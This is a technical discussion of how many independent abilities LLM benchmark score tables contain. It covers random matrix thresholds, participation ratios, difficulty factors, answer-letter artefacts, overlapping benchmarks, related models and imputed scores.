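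Some of the eight skills also look weak individually. Social and ethical judgment has no loading above 0.38. A factor with an eigenvalue of 1 spread randomly over 44 tasks would have a typical loading of 0.15 and a largest loading of around 0.37. Pythia-Chat-7B has the highest score for graduate-level reasoning, ahead of far more capable systems.

At least three of the other factors have several loadings of 0.7 or more, which noise would not produce, but they may not be separate abilities. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and favors a few large loadings on each. Zhu points out that when data have a strong general factor, such a rotation divides the general variance among factors that only appear independent.

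### What the participation ratio counts

*BenchScope* treats the participation ratio as an upper bound on the number of independent dimensions. The ratio approaches 1 when a single eigenvalue dominates. For most benchmarks, the paper subtracts each task's pass rate from a table of which models passed which tasks, then computes the ratio from the resulting eigenvalues. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks that 153 models attempted, has a ratio of 28.9, compared with 134.9 for a table of pure noise of the same shape.

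*BenchScope* shuffled the results for comparison, and only eight BigCodeBench components exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled values. The first component was twelve times its threshold, and the eighth was only 1.03 times its threshold. A separate parallel analysis in the same paper gives nine components. The table lists these counts with the participation ratio and the largest participation ratio that the first component's share would allow.

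| Benchmark | First component's share | Largest possible ratio | Participation ratio | Parallel analysis | Kaiser's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 81.0% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.0% | 7.3 | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench | 16.5% | 36.7 | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |

The largest possible participation ratio is 1 divided by the square of the first component's share. The actual ratios are close to this maximum because squaring the shares makes small components almost irrelevant. The ratio therefore mostly measures the size of the first component and gives little information about how many others are real. BFCL has a ratio of 1.5 but three factors by parallel analysis (the paper's main text mentions only one), while BigCodeBench has a ratio of 29 and eight or nine factors.

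The same applies to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Their ratio across 4,576 models is 1.7, which *BenchScope* describes as roughly two effective axes. The first component accounts for 75.6% of the variance, and if the other five were noise with equal variance, the ratio would also be 1.7. Rounding it up to two therefore suggests a second factor that may not exist.

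In simulated tables with 1 to 20 known abilities, the participation ratio was 1.5 to 8 times the true number. It still ranked the tables almost perfectly by number of abilities, which supports using it to compare the breadth of benchmarks. Parallel analysis came closer to the true numbers.

*BenchScope* then tested how many of BigCodeBench's eight significant components are reproducible. It split the models into random halves 50 times and compared the components from each half. The correlation between halves was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 for the rest. The paper concludes that two or three dimensions are reliable.

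That may be too pessimistic. Halving the number of models doubles the aspect ratio and raises the detection threshold by 41%, so a real factor 20% above the threshold in the full table would be below it in each half, and its loadings would look like noise. The split still shows that 153 models are too few to tell reliably what the third and later components measure.

### Counting by prediction

Another way to count factors is to keep those that improve predictions of scores the analysis has not used. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, first using their average and then using three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Compared with the average, three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 in standardised units, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The reduction was 0.021 with two factors,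 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters, was also best with four factors.

These gains suggest that the benchmarks have more structure than the single factor that parallel analysis kept. But part of the improvement may come from better weights. Even if the scores depended on only one factor, a plain average would not be the best predictor if some benchmarks measured that factor more accurately than others. Using several factor scores would let the regression give the accurate benchmarks more weight. A fair comparison therefore needs the best single index. The first of Zhu's three factors cannot serve as that index because it explained only 11% of the variance by itself. The result also depends on the prediction method, since both linear methods did better with three factors but both methods based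 on decision trees did considerably worse.

Prediction can also lead to much higher counts. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), which studies how models benefit from additional computation on long tasks, summarised 29 benchmark measurements by their principal components and chose 19 components by prediction error alone. These can hardly be 19 separate abilities, because the study applied the components to ten model versions, and ten points span at most nine dimensions. A component with little variance may help a particular forecast, or do no harm, without representing anything that several benchmarks share.

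The number of factors that gives the best predictions can also be lower than the true number. Dobriban and Owen note that the best number for estimating the underlying signal can be much smaller than the true one, because including a poorly estimated factor adds more error than it removes.

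## Bounded, binary and outlying scores

Much of the theory in the previous sections was first derived for normally distributed scores. But benchmark scores are bounded percentages, the answer to a single question is right or wrong, and an evaluation run occasionally fails completely. The shape of the distribution alone matters little. More serious errors arise when a whole row of the table is unusual, or when scores rise with ability along a curve instead of a straight line.

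### What holds without normal scores

Baik and Silverstein proved their limits for data made by filling a table with independent entries from one distribution with a finite fourth moment, then mixing the columns linearly to create the correlations. When they repeated their simulation of 200 rows and 100 columns using only −1 and 1 as entries, the top two sample eigenvalues were 4.71 and 3.62, close to the predicted 4.67 and 3.75. With 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the eigenvalues were 4.67 and 3.76.

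The fluctuations are also similar for many distributions. *Universality for the largest eigenvalue of sample covariance matrices with general population* (2013) calls this edge universality for the extreme eigenvalues. For factors above the detection threshold, Jiang and Bai (2018), in *Generalized Four Moment Theorem and an Application to CLT for Spiked Eigenvalues*, showed that replacing the entries with normal ones leaves the eigenvalue's limiting distribution unchanged. Their result requires the probability of an entry larger than τ to shrink faster than 1/τ⁴, which is always true of bounded scores. It also requires that none of the independent variables behind the data dominates the factor, unless those variables have the same fourth moment as a normal variable.

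In *Asymptotics of eigenstructure of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked models*, Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues (2018) found that correlation matrices have the same threshold, limiting eigenvalue and overlap between estimated and true loadings as covariance matrices. This result requires the data to have slightly more than four finite moments.

However, for normal scores whose correlations are all non-negative, standardising the columns always reduces the sampling error of the first eigenvalue. With 96 models and twelve benchmarks that correlate at 0.79, the formulas give the eigenvalue a standard deviation of 1.40 for the covariance matrix and 0.28 for the correlation matrix. Most of the variation in the covariance eigenvalue comes from chance changes in the total variance, which standardising fixes at 12.

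These results apply to large tables, and right-or-wrong answers can be far from normal in small ones. A question that only one of 24 models answers correctly has a standardised fourth moment of 22, compared with 3 for a normal variable. Ali therefore uses simulated reference tables that keep each question's pass rate. In simulations with 100 rows and no shared factor, at least one eigenvalue exceeded the Marchenko-Pastur edge in 4.6% of tables based on 43 questions and 8.3% of tables based on 173, so the edge is a reasonable guide for independent binary answers but not an exact test.

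### Outlying rows

Suppose all the scores in a table are independent, and we then multiply each model's row by its own random number, so that some models have more extreme scores than others on every benchmark. The columns remain uncorrelated, because a high score on one benchmark is still equally likely to accompany a high or a low score on another. But they are no longer independent, because an extreme score on one benchmark makes extreme scores on the others more likely.

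El Karoui (2009), in *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices*, worked out the distribution of the eigenvalues for data of this kind and showed that the usual Marchenko-Pastur equation does not hold. If one model in ten has scores twice as spread out as the rest, the upper edge rises from 1.83 to 2.18 at the aspect ratio of twelve benchmarks to 96 models. A permutation test does not correct for this, because shuffling each column separately breaks up the extreme rows and brings the edge back down to 1.83.

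El Karoui recommends plotting the length of each row, divided by √p, before relying on these results. In the standard models, these scaled lengths are almost equal when p is large. With only twelve benchmarks they vary more, and about 95% should lie between 0.6 and 1.4 if the scores are independent and normal. El Karoui also recommends plotting the angles between rows, which should be close to 90°.

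A single bad row can create a factor. If 96 models have independent scores on twelve benchmarks, but one model's evaluation run failed and left it four standard deviations below the other models' mean on every benchmark, that row alone gives each pair of benchmarks a correlation of about 0.14. It also lifts the largest eigenvalue to about 2.6, well above both the edge of 1.83 and the simulated 95% point of 1.79. The first component has positive and nearly equal weights, as a general capability would, but about two thirds of its variance comes from one model. A plot of row lengths would show the problem, because that model's length would be about 3.7.

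One outlying model could not explain the first eigenvalue in Zhu's table, because it would have to lie about 19 standard deviations from the rest on every benchmark to produce an average correlation of 0.79 in otherwise independent scores. Later factors are more vulnerable to outliers. When benchmarks correlate at 0.79, the part of each score that the general factor doesn't explain has a standard deviation of only 0.46. A model that scores 1.8 ordinary standard deviations lower than its general ability would predict is therefore four residual standard deviations low. If one faulty setup caused this on several coding benchmarks, the result could look like a coding factor. Repeating the analysis with each model left out in turn is an easy way to check for this.

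### How one ability produces a second factor

The two-step construction behind the theorems creates correlations by linear mixing, but a bounded score cannot keep rising linearly with ability. This limitation matters more for benchmarks than the shape of the distribution.

Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, pointed out that right-or-wrong questions of similar difficulty correlate more strongly, so differences in difficulty appear as additional factors. For example, if 80% of models pass one question and 20% pass another, their correlation is at most 0.25, even if every model that passes the hard question also passes the easy one, while two equally difficult questions can correlate at 1.

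The effect is milder when answers also contain noise, but it accumulates over many questions. Suppose each question has a hidden normal variable, a model passes when that variable exceeds a cutoff, and every pair of these variables correlates at 0.5. The right-or-wrong answers to two questions then correlate at 0.29 if both pass rates are 80% or both are 20%, and at 0.20 if one is 80% and the other 20%. With fifty questions at each pass rate, the second population eigenvalue is 5.6 and the remaining 98 are each 0.7. The second eigenvalue easily exceeds a threshold based on noise, even though only one ability connects the questions.

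Ferguson found that the same thing happens between whole tests. In the invented example below, easy benchmarks average 80% and hard ones 20%. Each score depends only on ability, with no measurement error.

| Ability, in standard deviations from the mean | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 20.9% | 0.1% | 20.8 |
| −1 | 57.5% | 1.4% | 56.1 |
| 0 | 88.3% | 11.7% | 76.6 |
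| +1 | 98.6% | 42.5% | 56.1 |
| +2 | 99.9% | 79.1% | 20.8 |

Raising a model's ability from −1 to 0 adds about 31 points on the easy benchmark and 10 on the hard one. From 0 to +1, the gains are swapped. If abilities are normally distributed, an easy and a hard benchmark correlate at 0.67, although both rank the models in the same order. With six easy and six hard benchmarks, the first eigenvalue is 10.0 and the second is 2.0.

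The second eigenvalue in Zhu's table is 0.91, less than half of that. Curvature could therefore explain it, but so could a real second factor or a single benchmark with a large specific variance.

McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, explained why a linear analysis finds two factors here. A curved relation between score and ability can be approximated by a straight line plus a quadratic term. For normally distributed ability x, this gives

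$$y_j = m_j + b_j x + c_j\,\frac{x^2-1}{\sqrt2} + u_j,$$

where $y_j$ is the score on benchmark j, $m_j$ is its mean and $u_j$ is its specific part. The quadratic term depends entirely on x but is uncorrelated with it, because very high and very low abilities both make it large. Factor analysis uses only correlations, so it treats the quadratic term as a separate factor. In the example, the straight line accounts for 83% of the variance in each benchmark and the quadratic term for most of the rest.

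The coefficient $c_j$ is negative for an easy benchmark, whose curve flattens near the ceiling, and positive for a hard one, whose curve steepens above the floor. The second factor's loadings therefore follow difficulty, and psychologists call such a factor a difficulty factor. McDonald found one in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns. The factor's loadings were a linear function of the test means, and the factor matched the quadratic term of a single ability.

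Even if the loadings vary with difficulty, the second factor is not necessarily an artefact. McDonald warns that easy and difficult tasks "may after all be different in kind". Hard mathematics problems might require long chains of reasoning that easy ones do not. Plotting the models' scores on the second component against their scores on the first can help distinguish an artefact from a real ability. In the example, the difference between easy and hard scores rises from 20.8 to 76.6 and falls again, so the points would form an arch. A real second ability would scatter the points, because two models of equal general ability could differ in it.

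### Repeated answers from one model

Ali investigated whether question-level eigenvalues show that language models lack the same pieces of knowledge. If a group of questions all require a fact that some models lack, those models should fail the whole group. But the way answers are produced can create the same pattern.

The simplest test has one model answer the same questions many times. The model's knowledge does not change between passes, so it cannot cause the answers to two questions to correlate across passes. The correct null model is therefore independence, and the Marchenko-Pastur edge applies directly. Ali ran twelve such tests, each with 30 to 100 passes, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text) and GSM8K (school mathematics). When every answer had its own random seed, no eigenvalue exceeded the edge in any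 of the tests.

The results changed when all the questions in a pass shared a seed or a prompt.

| Model and shared element | Questions | Edge | Largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalues above edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, random seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, worked examples in prompt | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, worked examples in prompt | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 | 2 |

With a shared seed, the same random numbers determine every answer in a pass. If they make the letter B more likely, the model answers B more often throughout the pass, so it does better on questions whose correct answer is B and worse on the others. The correct letter explained 73% of the variance in the first eigenvector's loadings.

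A test of the average score would have missed the effect, because the gains and losses cancelled out in the total number of correct answers.

Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters in the shared examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its answers agreed more between passes that shared an example.

A negative result in these tests is only weak evidence that no small group of questions shares a factor. In simulations using Llama-3-8B's pass rates on its 173 questions, the edge test always detected a factor shared by all the questions at a latent correlation (the correlation between the hidden variables behind the answers) of 0.05. When only nine questions shared a factor, the test detected it in at most 12% of simulated tables, even at a latent correlation of 0.2.

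### Answer letters across 24 models

To compare models, Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models from ten families. Each question has four options, and every model answered it four times, with the options rotated so that the correct answer appeared once under each letter. With the options in their original order, the models' accuracy ranged from 35.0% to 72.8%.

The null model here is a single skill instead of independence, and Ali fitted several versions of it. In one of them, the probability that model m answers question i correctly is

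$$P_{mi}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's skill, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ determines how sharply the probability rises with skill. (Here θ is a skill, not the strength of a factor.) Psychometricians call this the two-parameter logistic model. The simpler Rasch model gives every question the same $a_i$, and other versions add a chance of guessing correctly. After fitting a model, Ali simulated many tables from it and compared each real eigenvalue with the simulated eigenvalues at the same position. The curve is already bounded, so the simulated tables contain whatever difficulty factor a single skill would produce.

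In the original option order, the first eigenvector measured skill, and its scores correlated at 0.94 with accuracy. The second eigenvalue was 49.9, larger than 99% of the second eigenvalues simulated from each of three one-skill models that allowed for guessing. It could have reflected a second skill, but no analysis of that table alone could have separated the effect of a question's content from the effect of its correct answer's letter.

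The rotations could separate the effect of the correct answer's letter from that of the question's content, because they changed only the letter. In each of the other three rotations, Ali compared a question's loading with its own loading in the original order and with the average original loading of questions that had the same correct letter as its new one. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.64 with the letter-based average and −0.06 to 0.16 with the question's own original loading. The second factor followed the answer letters, even though the table records only whether each answer was right.

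One model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounted for much of the second eigenvalue's size. It answered "A" in 81% of its replies, so it tended to get questions right when the correct answer was A and wrong otherwise. Removing it lowered the second eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, while removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4. This is a milder version of the outlying-row problem, because the model's row was unusually high on some questions and low on others. Without Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller excess over the one-skill models remained in later eigenvalues.

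### What remained after rotation

Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four rotations. This largely removes lucky guesses. The probability that a model guessing with fixed preferences for the four letters succeeds in every rotation is the product of those preferences, which is at most 1/256.

The stricter scoring left 391 questions that some models passed and others failed. These form the 24-model table discussed earlier, with an edge of 25.4. Tables simulated from the two-parameter model had a median second eigenvalue of 28.2, above the edge even though the model includes only one skill. The observed value of 29.0 is unremarkable by comparison. The loadings of the second eigenvector followed the questions' difficulty. They also grouped by subject, but no more strongly than chance once Ali removed the part that difficulty could explain.

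The edge was too low for the second eigenvalue but too high for later ones. The fourth eigenvalue was 20.8, well below the edge of 25.4, but it was at about the 99th percentile of the simulated values for that position. Later eigenvalues are smaller because the first two factors leave less variance for the rest, as in the parallel analysis of Zhu's table.

To check the second, third and fourth eigenvalues together, Ali took the highest of their three percentiles and calculated how often one-skill tables reached a value that high. The p-values were 0.026 for the two-parameter model and 0.041 for Rasch. The test rejected somewhat too often on simulated data, and recalibrating it gave p-values from 0.017 to 0.057.

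Near-duplicate models seem to cause much of this marginal excess. Before running the test, Ali had listed four groups of successive releases or fine-tuned versions. Keeping only one model from each group removed the excess in all 24 possible selections. Removing five other models at random left it in place in all 24 draws.

Later analyses measured how strongly the models' answers correlated after allowing for skill. Among the 276 pairs of models, the highest correlations were 0.40, between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and 0.27, between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ali did not test why the models in these pairs fail together, and shared gaps in knowledge remain a possible explanation.

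The excess was also not significant when Ali removed Llama-3.2-1B alone, or dropped the 217 questions that had at least one unreadable reply. Because the result depends on so few models and on how unreadable replies are treated, it is weak evidence for a second skill.

### Transforming the scores

Rotation works only for multiple-choice questions. For benchmark percentages, a common remedy is the logit transform, ln(s/(1−s)) for a score s between 0 and 1, which stretches the scale near the floor and ceiling. In the invented example of easy and hard benchmarks, the transform nearly straightens the curves and almost eliminates the second factor.

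The logit transform assumes that the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%. On a four-option test, random guessing scores about 25%, so the logit stops falling at about −1.1 and the curve remains bent at the bottom. Rescaling the scores so that chance becomes zero can fix this, but then models that score below chance have no logit. Faulty answer keys cause a similar problem at the top.

The logit is meant to remove a difficulty factor, but it can also create outliers because it magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the logit's standard error is 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.45 at 99%. The logit of a perfect score is infinite unless the analyst adjusts the score.

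Ranks require only that scores rise with ability. Every pair of benchmarks in the invented example has a rank correlation of 1, so the second factor disappears. Ranks also limit the influence of a failed run. The lowest of 96 ranks is only 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so a model in last place on all twelve benchmarks adds 0.03 to each correlation.

Random matrix theory covers similar data. El Karoui shows that classical results on the bulk hold when each score is the population percentile of one of several correlated normal variables. The proof requires the largest population eigenvalue to remain bounded as the table grows. Independent benchmarks satisfy this condition, but a general factor shared by a growing number of benchmarks would violate it.

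Ranks have the disadvantage of treating all gaps alike. If forty models score between 98% and 99% on an easy benchmark, their order is mostly noise, but ranks spread them out as widely as forty models with real differences. Among the strongest models, the easy benchmark then correlates poorly with a hard one. As a result, a weaker difficulty factor can return.

To work fully, transforms would have to make the relation between every pair of tests linear, which McDonald notes is not possible in general. With twelve benchmarks, an analyst has only twelve transforms with which to straighten 66 relations. This can succeed if one ability and twelve curves produced the scores, but whether they did is part of what the analysis is meant to establish. Transforms do not help with right-or-wrong answers, because any transform of a two-valued column gives another two-valued column with the same correlations,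 apart from a possible change of sign.

### Tetrachoric correlations

Psychologists developed the tetrachoric correlation for pairs of right-or-wrong answers. It assumes that each answer depends on whether a hidden normal variable passes a cutoff, as in the earlier example with a hundred questions, and estimates the correlation between the hidden variables. In that example, it gives 0.5 for every pair and removes the difficulty factor. In *BenchScope*, using the tetrachoric correlation roughly halves the participation ratio of pass-or-fail tables.

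Guessing can bring the difficulty factor back. Suppose that in the same example, a model that doesn't know an answer guesses correctly a quarter of the time. Pass rates rise from 80% and 20% to 85% and 40%. The tetrachoric correlation falls to 0.40 between two easy questions, 0.18 between two hard ones and 0.20 between an easy and a hard one. A single factor would require the easy-hard correlation to be 0.26, the geometric mean of the other two, so the analysis finds a second factor again.

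A matrix of correlations other than ordinary ones can also have negative eigenvalues, as McDonald mentions. With 24 models, the individual estimates are very imprecise, and when no model passes the hard question and fails the easy one, the estimate goes to its maximum of 1. The Marchenko-Pastur edge does not apply to a matrix of these correlations, so the analyst would still have to simulate the threshold.

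### Simulating one skill

The analyst can avoid these problems by leaving the data unchanged and comparing them with data simulated from a fitted one-skill model. The simulation can include guessing, unequal pass rates and the exact size of the table. However, the threshold then depends on how the analyst assumes skill leads to correct answers.

Ali accepts a fitted model only if the observed first eigenvalue lies between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the model's simulations, reasoning that a model that can't reproduce skill can't be used to test for anything beyond it. This check excludes some poor choices, but it is unreliable. It always accepted the Rasch model for tables simulated from the two-parameter model, where it was wrong, but only 23% of the time for tables simulated from the Rasch model itself.

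A second skill can also go undetected under a one-skill model, because the difficulty factor the model produces raises the threshold. Ali measured this by adding a second skill, independent of the first, to 125 science and mathematics questions in simulated tables. The combined test detected the second skill in more than 90% of tables when it was as strong as the first, but in only about 20% when it was half as strong. The median second eigenvalue was 28.2 without a second skill and 28.3 with the weaker one. The unremarkable second eigenvalue of 29.0 in the real data is therefore good evidence against a second skill of equal strength across those questions, but little evidence for or against one half as strong.

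More flexible null models can be even harder to reject. For the original option order, Ali fitted a null model in which a preference for certain letters affects every answer, including answers an AI model partly knows. The combined test did not reject it (p = 0.079), although the second eigenvalue alone was still unusually large (p = 0.010). However, this null model did not reproduce how often the real AI models were right in exactly one rotation or in all four, so passing the combined test is not a good reason to believe it. If an analyst keeps adding flexibility until nothing exceeds the threshold, the null model will eventually be able to fit the effects of a real second skill as well.

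## Overlapping benchmarks and related models

The Marchenko-Pastur edge applies when the benchmarks are independent and every model is an independent draw. An eigenvalue clearly above the edge is evidence that at least one of these conditions fails, but it doesn't show which. Two near-identical benchmarks can produce such an eigenvalue when there is no general factor, and several versions of the same model can produce one even when no two benchmarks are related.

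*The Evaluation Blind Spot* infers "genuine correlation structure" from such an eigenvalue, in a derivation that assumes independent rows. If the rows are independent, the structure is real but may involve only two of the twelve benchmarks. If they are not, there may be no such structure. *Phase Transitions and Order Parameters in Correlation Matrices* describes such eigenvalues as revealing structure "not contained in the null Wishart model". (A Wishart matrix is, up to scaling, the sample covariance matrix of independent normal rows.) This wording is safer because it leaves open which assumption failed.

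### Duplicate benchmarks

*BenchScope* found a rank correlation of 0.96 between BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In seven subpopulations, the correlation ranged from 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.97 within the Qwen family.

A table with these two benchmarks and ten others that are unrelated to them and to each other would have no general factor. Its first population eigenvalue would still be 1.96, the variance of an equally weighted composite of the two near-duplicates. With 96 models, the spike formula gives an expected sample eigenvalue of about 2.2, above the edge of 1.83.

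The first eigenvector and the mean correlation both help distinguish this case from a general factor. About three quarters of the eigenvector's squared weight should fall on the two near-duplicates, with sampling noise spreading the rest over the other ten benchmarks as positive and negative loadings. Under a general factor with equal loadings, any two benchmarks would carry only a sixth of the squared weight. With one pair at 0.96 and 65 pairs at zero, the mean correlation is 0.015, which is below the 0.021 needed for significance in a table of this size. A general factor with the same first eigenvalue would require a mean correlation of 0.087.

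Larger groups of duplicates have larger effects, because m benchmarks that correlate at r with each other produce an eigenvalue of 1+(m−1)r. *BenchScope* reports a mean correlation of 0.95 between MMLU-Pro's 14 subject categories. An analyst who entered the categories as separate columns would get an eigenvalue of about 13 from this one benchmark.

Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from MMLU, but this overlap can't explain all of their general factor. Even if those nine were exact copies, with all 36 correlations among them equal to 1, the other 30 pairs would have to average at least 0.41 to produce the observed mean of 0.73.

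When a general factor does exist, duplicate benchmarks change its weights more than its size. Suppose ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.5. Adding two copies of one of them raises the first component's share of the variance only from 55% to 57%, but it raises that benchmark's total share of the squared weights from 10% to 32%. The "general" score then depends heavily on one test.

A correlation of 0.96 does not prove that two benchmarks overlap in content. If BBH's puzzles and MMLU-Pro's academic questions each had a loading of 0.98 on one general factor, they would correlate at 0.96 even with no questions or other skills in common. Dropping one of them helps show whether the rest of the table depends on the pair. When *BenchScope* removed MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard's six benchmarks, the participation ratio of 1.7 changed by less than 0.02. If BBH and MMLU-Pro had been the only correlated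 pair, the ratio would have risen from about 4.6 to 5. The leaderboard's dominant first component therefore doesn't depend on this pair.

### Shared formats, graders and software

Benchmarks with different content can still share a testing method. Suppose h measures how well a model handles a certain answer format, and benchmark j depends on h with strength $c_j$. If h has variance 1 and is unrelated to the capability of interest, it adds $c_jc_k$ to the covariance between benchmarks j and k. A capability factor adds a term of the same form. *AI Cartography* derives this result for its own factor model and lists format adherence, prompting style and evaluator quirks as possible sources of such a factor.

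Even a small effect can be visible. If h accounts for 10% of the variance in each of twelve otherwise unrelated benchmarks, every pair correlates at 0.1. With 96 models, the expected first eigenvalue is 2.3. The eigenvector exposes a duplicate pair, but it doesn't help here because its weights are all positive and about equal.

Using one evaluation procedure for every model removes some artefacts but not this one. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran every test with EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness. That prevents developers from choosing favourable settings, but if the software fails to parse the way one model writes its answers, that model loses marks on every benchmark that parses answers the same way. A language model that grades several benchmarks could have a similar effect if it gives higher scores to a particular style. To separate format from capability, an analyst has to vary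 the format while keeping the content fixed, as Ali did by rotating the answer options.

### Copies among the models

Leaderboards list fine-tuned versions, successive releases and several reasoning settings of the same model. *AI Cartography* calls this pseudo-replication and warns that it inflates precision and biases the apparent structure towards the dominant model families.

Exact copies are the easiest case to calculate, because they leave the correlations unchanged. If a table of n rows consists of n/k distinct models, each entered k times, the correct edge is

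$$\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{p}{n/k}}\right)^2=\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{pk}{n}}\right)^2.$$

With twelve benchmarks and 96 rows, the noise edge rises from 1.83 to 2.91 if the rows are 24 models repeated four times each. An analyst who counted 96 independent models would usually judge the first eigenvalue significant even in pure noise. The detection threshold √(p/n) also doubles, from 0.35 to 0.71, so a real factor has to be twice as strong to separate from the noise.

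The usual permutation test doesn't detect this problem. Shuffling each column separately breaks up the copies' matching rows, so the shuffled tables behave like 96 independent models and reproduce the lower edge.

### Partly similar models

Real relatives are similar but not identical. Let ρ be the share of the variance on a benchmark that lies between families, so that two models from the same family have scores that correlate at ρ. An n×n matrix R can record these relationships, with 1 on the diagonal, ρ for each pair of relatives and 0 for unrelated models. A separable covariance model combines R with the benchmarks' correlation matrix C:

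$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_{ij},z_{i'j'})=R_{ii'}\,C_{jj'},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j. If the benchmarks are independent, C is the identity matrix and only the relationships between models remain.

The effect on chance correlations is easy to work out. The sample correlation between two independent benchmarks is approximately the average of the products $z_{i1}z_{i2}$, and its variance is the sum of all the squared entries of R, divided by n². With independent models this equals 1/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give the same variance:

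$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,i'}R_{ii'}^2}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho^2}\quad\text{for families of equal size } k.$$

The formula has ρ² because two related models reinforce a chance correlation only to the extent that they are alike on both benchmarks. Moderate similarity therefore reduces the effective number of models less than one might expect. In families of four with ρ = 0.5, the 96 models produce about as much chance correlation as 55 independent ones would. For estimating a benchmark's average score, they are equivalent to only 38, because that formula has ρ instead of ρ².

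Substituting the effective sample size into the usual edge formula gives an approximation. A generalisation of the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the large-table edge directly from the eigenvalues $t_1,\dots,t_n$ of R:

$$b=\min_{0<s<1/(\gamma t_{\max})}\left[\frac1s+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{t_i}{1-\gamma t_i s}\right].$$

When the models are independent, every $t_i$ is 1 and the minimum is the usual (1+√γ)². When they come in families of size k, each family contributes one eigenvalue of 1+(k−1)ρ and k−1 eigenvalues of 1−ρ. The table shows the results for twelve benchmarks and 24 families of four models.

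| Correlation within families, ρ | Effective sample size | Edge from effective sample size | Edge from full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 2.57 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 24 | 2.91 | 2.91 |

The approximation is good here because the families are equal in size. One large family among unrelated models can instead produce an isolated eigenvalue of its own. If 24 of the 96 models belong to a single family with ρ = 0.5 and the other 72 are unrelated, the expected first eigenvalue is about 2.2, even though the benchmarks are independent. Its eigenvector is close to the family's average profile, with positive weights on benchmarks where the family happens to do well and negative weights where it does badly. The "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found has this form, so the number of related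 releases may have helped lift it above the noise.

An analyst can't estimate R from the scores without constraints, because 96 models form 4,560 pairs and twelve benchmarks provide only twelve numbers per model. The relationships between models have to come from outside information, such as which base model each one started from.

### One row per family, or whole families at a time

The simplest remedy is to keep one row per base model, which discards data but makes the independence assumption more plausible. The choice of row can affect the result, so the analysis is worth repeating with different choices, as Ali did when checking whether near-duplicate models caused a marginal excess.

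*The Evaluation Blind Spot* reports a check of this kind for twelve benchmarks and the stronger half of its models. De-duplicating the 148 models to 96 families lowered the participation ratio from 4.80 to 4.33, and the smaller number of rows would explain less than 0.1 of that drop. Related models had therefore made the suite look slightly broader than it was. If their only effect were to inflate the first factor, they would be expected to make it look narrower.

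Another way to get one row per model is to merge its versions. Epoch AI combined the reasoning settings of each model by taking the highest score on each benchmark. The merged row can contain a set of scores that no single setting achieved. Taking the highest score also favours models with many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. This happens on every benchmark, so it adds to the correlation between benchmarks, though probably only slightly. If noise between settings has a standard deviation of 0.3, and half the models have four settings and the rest have one, the correlation rises by about 0.02. Averaging the settings would avoid this bias.

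Analysts who want to keep all the rows can bootstrap by family, drawing whole families with replacement. The spread of the resulting eigenvalues or loadings then reflects the number of families instead of the number of rows. This method still has the ordinary bootstrap's weakness below the detection threshold, so it is better for measuring the uncertainty of a strong factor than for testing whether a weak one exists.

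A permutation test can move families as blocks. With families of four, each benchmark's column is shuffled separately, and the four scores of one family move together to the rows of another. This breaks the relation between benchmarks but preserves the similarity between relatives. With exact copies, the shuffled tables have the correct edge of 2.91. Only families of equal size can swap rows, so few permutations are possible if the sizes vary a lot. Simulating scores with a family effect is then more practical.

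Shuffling scores only within each family tests whether a model that beats its relatives on one benchmark also tends to beat them on others. The shuffle preserves the differences between families, including any general factor that separates strong families from weak ones, so a positive result can't be due to differences between developers or base models. But most of the variation in capability may lie between families, so a negative result would be only weak evidence against a general factor.

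### Missing scores

Few models have a score on every benchmark, and the method of filling the gaps affects the eigenvalues. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores, applied a logit transform, and then filled the gaps with nearest-neighbour imputation. For each gap, this method finds the five models whose other scores are most similar and averages their scores on the missing benchmark, giving closer neighbours more weight.

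An imputed score contains less specific variance than a real one, because averaging over five neighbours cancels most of the variation specific to each. But it retains the common factor, because the neighbours are models of similar ability. Suppose every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, 40% of the scores in each column are missing at random, and the five neighbours have equal weight and exactly the same general ability as the model. The correlation in the completed table is then about 0.60, and with twelve benchmarks the first eigenvalue rises from 6.5 to 7.5. Real neighbours match less exactly, which reduces the effect.

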